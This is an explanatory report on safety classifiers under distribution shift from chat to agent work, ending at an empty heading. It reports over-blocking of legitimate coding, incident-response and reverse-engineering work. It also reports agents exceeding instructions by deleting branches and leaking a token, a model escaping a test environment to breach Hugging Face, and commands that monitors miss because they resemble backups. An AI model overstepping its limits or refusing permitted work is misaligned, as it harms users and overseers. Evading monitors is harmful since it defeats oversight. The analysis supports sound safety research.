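# Safety classifiers under distribution shift from chat to autonomous agent workloads

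## Misuse classifiers, agent transcripts and distribution shift

A misuse classifier automatically scores text for signs that a user is seeking help with prohibited harm, such as writing malware or making a chemical weapon. Companies that offer large language models use these scores to decide which requests to allow. Developers built many of these classifiers on conversations between users and models. The same models now also work as agents that run commands, open files and search the web over many steps, and the record of that work looks little like a conversation. *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier for agents, notes that safety classifiers still focus mainly on conversational content and deal less directly with tool use.

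Distribution shift occurs when a classifier is used on data that differs from its training data. Here, the source distribution is chat, which developers used to build the classifier, and the target distribution is agent work, which it now has to classify.

### From a request to an action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why people get logged out of a website right after they sign in. The classifier turns the text into a score between 0 and 1, say 0.02. The system compares the score with a threshold, say 0.80, and since 0.02 is lower, the answer goes through. A request for working ransomware might score 0.97 and raise an alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule as

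alarm if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X is what the classifier reads, f is its trained scoring function, b is a constant, σ is the logistic function (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and τ is the threshold.

Engineers choose the threshold τ according to which mistakes they most want to avoid; the rule itself doesn't determine that it should be 0.80. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a set of labelled examples. Different weights would have produced a different threshold from the same scores.

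OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists three responses to an alarm: blocking the output, routing the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalating the case for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. An innocent user who is switched to a weaker model, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes for Claude Fable 5, loses only some quality in the answer. Enforcement can do far more harm. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious traffic above certain thresholds can lead the company to suspend access for a whole organisation that does not give its users separate identifiers. These responses are separate from the model's own training to refuse harmful requests.

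### Three kinds of classifier

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark text as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) is the standard early example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specialised design, in which Anthropic researchers fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

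Fine-tuning usually improves a classifier's accuracy on the task it was trained for, but the classifier can then keep doing that task when asked a different question. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a model to recognise harmful cyber requests, then asked it whether the user was French in similar conversations. The model still answered "yes" to the harmful ones, although it had answered the new question correctly before the training.

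A prompted language model can classify text without special training. Engineers write an instruction that describes the prohibited behaviour, attach the text and read the model's reply. To get a score, Martin and Roger had the model answer 1 or 0 and computed P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)) from the probabilities of the two answers. Kramár and colleagues used the model's verdict directly, which leaves no threshold to adjust. This method is expensive to run because a second large model has to read everything that passes through the first.

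An activation probe avoids most of that cost. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, and the probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form it multiplies the activations at each token by a learned set of weights and averages the results:

f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

with x_j the activations at token j, w the weights and n the number of tokens. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The price of the saving is that a probe works only with the model whose activations it learned to read.

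Developers often chain different kinds of classifier in a cascade, where one that needs little compute passes only uncertain or flagged cases to one that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without acting on its results. The first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of queries.

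### What an agent transcript holds

The table sets an invented chat beside an invented agent transcript. Both concern the login bug, and both are harmless.

| Part of the record | Chat | Agent transcript |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Asks why people get logged out right after they sign in | Tells the agent to fix the bug that logs people out right after they sign in |
| Model text | Explains that the session probably expires at once, and where to check | A note before each step, then a closing summary of the fix |
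| Tool calls | None | `grep -rn "session" src/auth`; an edit to `session.py`; `pytest tests/test_auth.py` |
| Tool results | None | `session.py:41: SESSION_TTL = 0`; `test_rejects_stolen_token PASSED`; `test_blocks_password_guessing PASSED` |

A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a command or use an outside program. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The surrounding application executes the call, puts the output into a tool result and sends the longer record back to the model. This loop repeats until the model stops making calls.

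In that format, the application returns tool results in messages with the user's role, so a classifier that reads "user messages" may also be reading files and program output that no person typed. In the invented transcript, the phrases "stolen token" and "password guessing" come from the names of ordinary tests, not from the user.

Real sessions are much longer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, containing over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine tool calls per prompt and 110 per session. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, which are typed instructions that operate a computer directly. The developers had opted in to public logging, so they may not be typical, but a more typical sample would be unlikely to resemble chat either.

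### Measuring the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that a classifier flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items it misses, and recall is one minus the FNR. An item may be a single tool call, a request or a whole session, and an FPR is hard to interpret without knowing which.

Prevalence is the share of traffic that really is misuse, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Take a million requests of which 100 are misuse, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. A classifier with an FPR of 0.1% per request and an FNR of 10% catches 90 of the 100 and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is 90 / 1,090, or 8.3%. In general, with π for prevalence,

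precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

So eleven alarms in twelve are false, at an FPR that sounds excellent. Misuse is rare enough that the benign traffic dominates the sum.

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of requests that score 0.8 should be misuse. Engineers also use "calibrating" in a different sense, to mean choosing a threshold that meets a target error rate. A threshold can meet that target even when the scores are poor probability estimates.

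AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the definition

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful item and S⁻ that of a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No threshold appears in the formula, and most of the comparisons it averages have no bearing on the few highest-scoring benign items, which decide the false alarms.

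Gao's own experiment shows how much AUROC can differ from performance at a fixed threshold. The probe had to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool result, with ten attempts at each case. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. At a threshold that Gao had fixed in advance to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. The sample of 38 unsafe cases is small, and planted instructions are a different problem from misuse by users, but the same gap can arise with any classifier that needs a threshold.

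### Why a threshold belongs to its traffic

A classifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of benign traffic that scores above the threshold τ, so it can change when the traffic changes, even if the classifier and τ stay the same.

Thresholds sit far out in the tail of benign scores, so a small shift in those scores can change the FPR greatly. Suppose that the scores of benign chat requests, measured in log-odds (before the logistic function is applied), follow a bell curve with mean −5 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of −1.91 then gives an FPR of 0.1%. If benign agent requests have the same spread but a mean of −4, the same threshold flags 1.8% of them, eighteen times as many. If their mean is −6, it flags about 0.002%. Users would welcome fewer false flags, but if the scores of harmful requests have fallen too, the classifier also misses more of those requests, and no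 alarm will reveal it.

Measurements support this in both directions. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on agent transcripts and set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign ones. With the thresholds unchanged, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign transcripts in the test set, 5.73% of 750 harmless stand-alone security requests, and only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions. The 5% figure would have overstated the false positive rate on ordinary coding by a factor of about nine. Because the probe was trained on agent transcripts, the result illustrates the principle but doesn't measure the effect of moving from chat to agents.

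Kramár and colleagues report a similar spread for the probe they selected. At a single threshold, its false positive rate was 0.7% on short coding requests, 6.71% on short benign security questions and 11.48% on benign multi-turn security conversations. Its false negative rate was 8.58% on short attacks and 26.25% on attacks that built up over several turns.

Even real chat traffic can differ from a chat dataset. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. These refusal rates only approximate false positive rates because they include correct refusals.

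### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the text that a classifier reads and y for the correct label, 1 for misuse and 0 for benign. The joint distribution p(x, y) says how often each text occurs with each label. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, one can factor it in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

The first factorization combines the distribution of texts with the probability that each text is misuse. The second combines the rate of misuse with the distributions of harmful and harmless requests. Each standard type of shift changes one factor, and p_s and p_t denote the source and target distributions.

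**Covariate shift** means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a log of two hundred failed logins is rare in chat but routine for an agent that repairs login code. The log is equally likely to be benign in both settings, but the classifier was trained on few examples like it. Scores that were exact probabilities would remain exact, but a change in the mix of benign texts is enough to change the FPR.

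**Label shift** means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose attackers prefer the agent product because it can carry out an attack as well as describe one, and misuse rises from 1 request in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, while harmful and harmless requests look the same as they did in chat. FPR, FNR and AUROC do not change. Precision in the example above rises from 8.3% to 31%, and the old scores are now too low if read as probabilities of misuse.

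**Concept shift** means that p(y|x) changes, so the same text needs a different label. If a chat user asks for a scan of a range of network addresses, the model explains how to use a common tool, which a policy may well allow. An agent with network access performs the scan, which the policy may forbid unless the user has authority over the network. A classifier that was perfect on chat would then mislabel the agent request. This happens partly because the classifier doesn't see the agent's permissions. If x included them, the two requests would be different inputs and the shift would be a covariate shift.

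Label shift and concept shift overlap, because by Bayes' rule a change in p(y) also changes p(y|x) for any ambiguous text. It is clearer to keep "concept shift" for cases where the correct label itself has changed. Papers also differ on what else must stay fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) holds p(x) constant under concept shift, whereas *Shift Happens* (2021) uses the term when either p(x) or p(y) is unchanged. *Shift Happens* adds that concept shift is generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between text and label has changed in an unknown way.

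The move from chat to agents usually brings all three kinds of shift at once. Commands and files enter the text, different people use the product for different ends, and some requests have consequences they did not have in chat. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that pure covariate shift and pure label shift have been criticised as insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a mixed form that covers both. Judgement is still needed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. The remedies depend on which shift is assumed. Importance weights, for instance, which make source data stand in for target data, normally presuppose covariate shift.

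### Misuse by a user and overreach by an agent

Agents can also cause harm without a malicious user. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its coding agent did more than it was asked to do. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the agent's actions. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an "auto mode" in which every tool call passes through this classifier.

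That classifier and a misuse classifier may correctly give opposite results on the same transcript. If the agent in the login example uploads the company's password file somewhere to "back it up", it has overstepped, though the user has done nothing wrong. If a user orders ransomware and the agent writes exactly that, the transcript shows misuse without overreach.

The methods carry over to some extent. Martin and Roger trained a model on conversations labelled for cyber harm caused by the user, then tested it on transcripts labelled for dangerous actions that nobody had requested. It gained 75% of the improvement that direct training on such transcripts would have given. This is evidence about training, but it doesn't justify quoting an FPR or threshold measured on one task for the other, because the benign items, the harmful items and their prevalence all differ.

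*AgentDoG* (2026) tested guard models on agent transcripts and found that many missed most of the unsafe ones, with ShieldGemma's recall below 10%. The paper's explanation is plausible and directly relevant to distribution shift: many of these models were trained on single prompts and short dialogues. But the benchmarks score whether a whole run was safe, which covers more than whether the user sought harm, so these results don't measure how often the models miss user misuse.

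## False alarms on coding and agent work in deployed systems

The fullest public record of a misuse classifier on live coding and agent work concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. Classifiers screened its traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). When one fired, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively, they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

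The 5% is a trigger rate, which counts both correct and mistaken alarms. Since almost all sessions are benign, a trigger rate below 5% means the average FPR is at most about 5%. The rate for coding agents could be much higher. For example, if a fifth of sessions were agent sessions and the rest were chats, alarms in 21% of the agent sessions and 1% of the chats would average 5%.

A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief interpreted the figure as an FPR and reported far more blocks in testing, often on common defensive security terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. The figure and the practitioner's report are compatible, because security work is probably a small part of Fable 5's traffic.

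### The July classifier

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier released with the model's return on 1 July blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, by an amount Anthropic did not report.

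The developer confirms that false alarms rose on coding work. This is weak evidence of distribution shift, though, because the classifier changed and the traffic did not. A retrained classifier can raise more false alarms on the same kind of code.

### The safety margin

Anthropic also chose to accept many of these false alarms by setting its cyber classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a safeguard, because a minor jailbreak that gets past the classifier may reach only material that Anthropic was blocking out of caution.

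In a later post, Anthropic divided cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading security software, taking stolen data off a victim's machines | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until better controls can limit access to known legitimate users |
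| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, IT administration, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow; any blocks are likely to be false positives from the margin |

Under these categories, "false alarm" can mean two things. Suppose a company hires a tester to break into its own network, and a classifier stops the tester's agent. The alarm is false if the label y means misuse by the user, since nobody sought prohibited harm, but correct if y means "a kind of request that Anthropic intends to block". On the same traffic and at the same threshold, the first label gives a higher FPR than the second. Users who complain about false alarms nearly always assume the first meaning.

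### One alarm in a long session

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 use a similar fallback. According to Anthropic's help page for these models, the classifiers run on every user request and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, memory and content from connectors (links to outside services). Text that the user never typed, such as the test names in the login-bug example, can therefore trigger a fallback. These checks are separate from Claude Code's auto mode.

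After an alarm, the weaker model re-runs the request and keeps the conversation until the user switches back. Switching back may not last, because the request that triggered the alarm is still in the conversation and can trigger it again. Users can turn automatic switching off, but then an alarm pauses the conversation, which stalls an agent left working alone. Customers who use Anthropic's API have to set up a fallback themselves; otherwise the model stops.

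Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, found the same arrangement in the Claude Code documentation for the Fable models. After a cyber flag, the session stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches models with a command. The documentation also warns that offensive security work frequently triggers the fallback, "often on the first request", and describes this as expected routing.

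Even a few alarms can have a large effect on agent work. SWE-chat sessions average 110 tool calls. In a session of that length, if a file opened at the tenth call triggers an alarm, the weaker model could end up handling the remaining 100. A count of alarms per request would record one event, even though about nine-tenths of the session ran on a model the user did not choose.

Anthropic's billing rules contain its only public ranking of false positive rates by subject. The company charges for certain refusals that arrive before any output, but only those from its classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier LLM development (building the most advanced language models). It says that these classifiers had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is the only other category on the help page and is not on this list, so its false positive rate was presumably the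 highest of the four. Biology is on the list even though Anthropic had accepted many false positives there at launch, before the August update described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic gives no numbers for the ranking and does not separate chat from agent work.

### What evaluators measured

Benchmark tasks help measure false alarms because nobody is using them to cause harm, so almost every alarm is false if the classifier is judged on detecting misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from June, before the new cyber classifier. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks with checkable outcomes. On those tasks, Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out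 which model did the work.

The 35% figure seems inconsistent with the evaluators' pass rates, which were 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a plain average over tasks, Opus 4.8 took part in only about 15% of them. Either the 35% measures something else or the averages use different weights.

The classifiers also block many questions on ordinary question-and-answer tests. Vals AI, which runs independent benchmarks, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The classifiers must therefore have stopped at least 37% of the questions, even though none involved commands or tool results. Many of the flags on Agents' Last Exam also fell on science questions. Broad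 blocking by subject explains both results at least as well as a shift from chat to agent transcripts does.

Fallback rates differ widely between benchmarks. A chart in the same article shows fallback on 100% of ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, while Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on only about 8% of tasks across its ten-test index, mostly on science questions. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) relays a launch-week test in which the model attempted all 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks without a safety refusal. The classifiers were meant to allow this work, since Anthropic lists fixing known vulnerabilities as benign. But a test that counts refusals can miss a switch to Opus 4.8, because the task still gets an answer.

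### Incident response and reverse engineering

Rob T. Lee is at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. His routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8 during initial testing, according to longform.social, which relays an article in the trade publication CSO. All of this work resembles items on Anthropic's benign list.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help investigate the breach, and that the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Citing the official account, Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, says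 Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work. Antipov attributes the refusals to safeguards that treated analysing an exploit almost like using one.

The work was plainly legitimate, but it is unclear what went wrong. Incident response is on the benign list, but reconstructing a working exploit could count as exploit development, which Anthropic intends to block. The model's own refusal training may also have contributed, which would not be a classifier error. The Cisco Talos article gives no refusal rate and argues that security teams should control their own models, so it is better evidence of the harm a block can do than of how often blocks occur.

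By autumn, complaints centred on reverse engineering, which means working out how a program or device functions without its source code. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that people trying to revive abandoned gadgets or remove advertising from their own televisions were running into safety checks in Claude Code, and that some users of OpenAI's Codex had received warnings or lost access to their accounts. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. This is unusually direct evidence that the alarms were errors, though it comes from a social media post, not a formal statement.

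Anthropic's position is less clear. Its July list classed reverse engineering of malware as benign use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* now warns that malware analysis may be interrupted, and the Opus help page lists vulnerability scanning of binaries (compiled programs) among the requests that may fall back. Cornelißen points out that this kind of analysis is central to reverse engineering. The safeguards may therefore have been following the written policy when they flagged a person studying the driver for their own 3D printer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* describes a limit unrelated to cyber misuse.

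The reports that best fit distribution shift involve ordinary code. According to *False Positives*, an article from it-daily, developers working in C, C++ and Rust triggered fallbacks when their files or prompts contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Both words have harmless technical uses, and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword. A classifier trained to detect danger in conversations could easily misread them. A classifier trained on plenty of code could also block these files if its threshold were too low. The reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they come from developers who were annoyed enough to complain.

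### How OpenAI screens Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that screens prompts, tool calls and outputs. A fast classifier first decides whether content concerns cybersecurity, at a threshold chosen to catch at least 90% of such content. A reasoning model then classifies that content as low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use, harmful or none of these. OpenAI reroutes some traffic and also uses the results to track risk by account.

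OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately hard set of borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. On user prompts, the reasoning model had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision, or about 1.7 false alarms for every correct one. On model responses, it had 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision, or about 3.1 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI said that it had favoured recall and that the system would sometimes block low-risk work. Testers who looked for misses still confirmed 132 of them.

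These precision figures do not describe ordinary Codex traffic, and they don't yield an FPR without the share of test items that were violations. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, with π as that share, gives

FPR = recall × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

The published recall and precision imply a false positive rate of about 15% if 10% of the test prompts were violations, and about 57% if 30% were.

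OpenAI tightened its safeguards later in the year. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on its flagship model, Sol, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges friction for benign users. As with Fable 5 in July, the classifiers changed, so more alarms would be expected even on identical traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of needless refusals, but OpenAI ran them on the model without its surrounding safeguards, so they do not measure classifier errors.

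User reports give little precise information about false alarms. In an OpenAI forum post titled *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, one customer says they received a warning after using Codex only to edit web pages. The customer could not see which content had triggered the warning, and readers cannot verify the story. Users also can't report rerouting they don't know about. A message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* shows that OpenAI was rerouting some users before it had added notices to Codex.

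### Separating policy from distribution shift

The earlier bell curves, centred on −5 for benign chat and −4 for benign agent work, show why a high alarm rate on agent work is hard to interpret. Suppose the developer now widens its safety margin by lowering the threshold from −1.91 to −3.36. The FPRs become:

| Benign traffic | Threshold −1.91 | Threshold −3.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.1% | 5% |
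| Agent | 1.8% | 26% |

The rows differ because of distribution shift, and the columns differ because of policy. A coding user who faces the 26% false alarm rate cannot tell how much each contributed. The two also compound each other. The wider margin increases the gap between chat and agent work from under 2 percentage points to 21, even though the scores are unchanged.

To separate the two, a developer would have to publish the FPR for each product surface (chat, coding agent, API), using one classifier version, one threshold, and samples that reviewers labelled by the same rules. It would need to report rates both per request and per session, because agent sessions are longer. The developer could then rescore the false alarms at the threshold from an earlier launch. Those that disappeared would be due to the wider margin, and those that remained would be mistakes the classifier made with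 more confidence. Sorting them by Anthropic's four categories would show how many involved debugging and how many involved dual-use work that the company had decided to restrict.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a breakdown. Outsiders cannot build one by comparing OpenAI's products, because OpenAI applies different safeguards in its API and in Codex. Both companies also relax some blocks for vetted security professionals, so production figures mix accounts that face different rules. The closest published results are the error rates Kramár and colleagues gave for one probe at a single threshold, measured on test sets rather than in live products.

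Customers can measure part of this themselves. Cisco Talos advises security teams to audit how often models refuse their requests. A team that knows its work is authorised can calculate its own FPR by counting every block as a false alarm. It could also submit the same tasks on the same day as plain questions and as agent sessions, and compare the rates. The results might not apply to other customers, since Anthropic says it is starting to consider an account's trust signals.

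## Commands, tool calls and file contents as classifier input

Unlike the developers who complained about blocked C++ and Rust files, researchers who run their own classifiers can control for some possible causes of an error. Their experiments give good reason to expect a classifier trained on conversation to misclassify agent transcripts, but few of these experiments separate the effect of the new format from the effects of the other changes that come with it.

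### Attack vocabulary in routine administration

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent deletes last year's system logs. The same command could appear in a transcript where an intruder tells an agent to delete the logs that record a break-in. If log deletion rarely comes up in chat except when someone is planning an attack, a classifier trained on chat may learn to treat it as a sign of an attack.

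Such a sign is a shortcut feature: it predicts the label in the training data without being what makes the label correct. Invented numbers show how costly a shortcut can be. Say that log deletion appears in 5% of harmful chat requests and 0.01% of benign ones. The likelihood ratio is

P(phrase | harmful) / P(phrase | benign) = 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500

so a classifier that weighs the phrase correctly for chat adds ln 500, or about 6.2, to the log-odds whenever it appears. If the phrase appears in 1% of benign agent requests and still in 5% of harmful ones, the ratio is only 5, and the classifier should add 1.6.

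This example assumes that benign agent requests without the phrase follow the earlier bell curve for benign chat, centred on −5, with the same threshold of −1.91. The old weight raises the mean score of benign requests with the phrase to 1.2, so the classifier flags practically all of them. If one benign request in a hundred contains the phrase, the FPR per request rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. With the correct weight, it would be 0.17%.

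Someone who read every request in full might label them the same way in both settings, which makes this a covariate shift. For a classifier that relies on the phrase, the effect resembles concept shift, because the probability of misuse given the phrase has fallen about a hundredfold even when misuse is equally common in both settings.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models detect misuse that consists largely of commands. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a computer, such as disabling a firewall, swapping a system program for a trojan or destroying logs. It also has 52 malicious prompts of the kind chatbots commonly receive, such as requests for fake news or a way to make cocaine. Nine models acted as the agent on an isolated machine. Four of them also served as prompted monitors,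 which read each run step by step and flagged the task if any step looked malicious.

On average, the monitors flagged 94% of the common prompts and 77% of the computer tasks. They had access to the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its commands. Given only the commands, they flagged an average of about 65% of the computer tasks, in a slightly different set that excluded immediate refusals. One task was to stealthily copy a user's pictures into a folder for later theft. The monitor given only the commands did not flag them, because creating a folder and copying image files into it is also what a backup does.

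Adding prose to a monitor's input did not always help. On a task to overheat a processor and force a shutdown, a monitor flagged the commands when they were its only input, but classified them as a legitimate stress test when the input also included the agent's reasoning.

Part of the gap between 94% and 77% probably comes from refusals. The agents refused 72% of the common prompts but only 23% of the computer tasks, and a refusal makes it nearly obvious that the monitor should flag the request. The monitors flagged 98% of the common prompts when the agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 98% of them, and 87% when it was Mistral Large 2, which refused 33%. Refusals don't seem to explain the whole gap, though. Even if the monitors flagged every refusal, they must have caught about 81% of the common prompts that Mistral Large 2 did not refuse, compared with about 65% of the computer tasks.

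The subject also changes between the two sets, from drugs and disinformation to computer security, which may account for some of the difference. Tian and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the monitors, so we can't tell whether a monitor recognises harm well or just flags too many runs. They wrote harmless versions of the computer tasks, but used them to test an agent's refusals rather than the monitors. Having the monitor summarise individual interactions before judging the whole run improved detection by up to 13%.

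### Harm inside a tool call's arguments

A single value can make a tool call harmful, even when no word in the call would stand out in conversation. For example, a hospital analyst's agent might call `query_clinical_data` with `dataset="adverse_events_summary"` to get figures on side effects. With `dataset="patient_records"`, the same call would fetch individual patients' files, perhaps for someone who isn't authorized to read them.

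To notice the difference, a classifier has to work out the structure of the call before it can judge the content. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can do this. They began with successful runs by five models on multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. A program then introduced a fault into one step of a run and cut the record off there, so the researchers knew exactly where it was. They kept about 90 records for each of twelve kinds of fault and used unedited runs as benign examples. They evaluated thirteen general-purpose language models and seven guard models.

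Five kinds of fault concern security: malicious instructions planted in a tool's description or in its output, and leaks of personal data, access keys or internal data. The other seven are operational, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a missing data type. None of the twelve is misuse by the user, so the results measure how well a model reads tool calls but are weak evidence of how many misuse attempts it would catch.

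The table gives results for six of the models when they were prompted to label each record safe or unsafe, without definitions of the risks. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign records that the model labeled safe, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Type | Recall | Benign records flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 14% | 2% | 56% |
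| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Guard | 7% | 1% | 53% |
| Google Cloud's guardrail | Guard | 91% | 80% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 53% | 35% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 92% | 83% | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General | 99% | 100% | 50% |

Recall here is the plain average over the twelve kinds of fault. Chen and colleagues report somewhat different averages, apparently because they count the benign records as a thirteenth kind.

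No model did much better than guessing on this question. The open-weight guard models flagged almost nothing, while most general models flagged nearly everything. Chen and colleagues suspect that the guards' training data contained few complex, multi-step agent attacks, and Llama Guard 3's results fit that explanation. It caught every leak of personal data, a familiar subject in chat moderation, but only 35% of leaked access keys and under 4% of the records with planted instructions.

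A low score on the operational faults is not a real failing in a guard model, because a missing data type is not harmful content. On the five security faults, gpt-oss-120b caught 83% and Llama Guard 3 caught 28%. But gpt-oss-120b also flagged 35% of benign records, and few people would keep using an agent that stopped a third of their harmless work. Llama Guard 3 has a slightly higher balanced accuracy than GPT-5 mini in the table, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion that general-purpose models consistently outperform guards on these records.

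Listing the risk categories greatly helped some models. Qwen3-14B flagged 86% of benign records when given only the plain question. When it had to choose between "benign" and four broad risk categories, it flagged only 16% of benign records and put 83% of the faulty ones in the right category. The same change did not help gpt-oss-120b. Its balanced accuracy fell below 50%, although it now had to name the right category as well as detect the fault.

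Chen and colleagues also looked for abilities that predict success on TraceSafe. Across models, TraceSafe scores had a correlation of 0.80 with a test of finding unsupported statements in text generated from structured data, 0.63 with a coding benchmark, and 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. Size was also a poor predictor, as scores did not improve steadily across Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Models did better on records with 15 or more steps than on those with five.

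Chen and colleagues infer from this that reading structured data is the main bottleneck and that safety training matters less. The first claim is plausible, but the second is less well supported, because jailbreak resistance measures whether a model refuses harmful requests itself, not how well it judges someone else's transcript. With only thirteen models, the observed correlation of 0.05 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The benchmark's design may also favour structural skill, since many of the edits break the match between a call and its declared format. By contrast, an agent ordered by a user to fetch patient records would normally make a well-formed call.

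### When the text refuses and the call goes ahead

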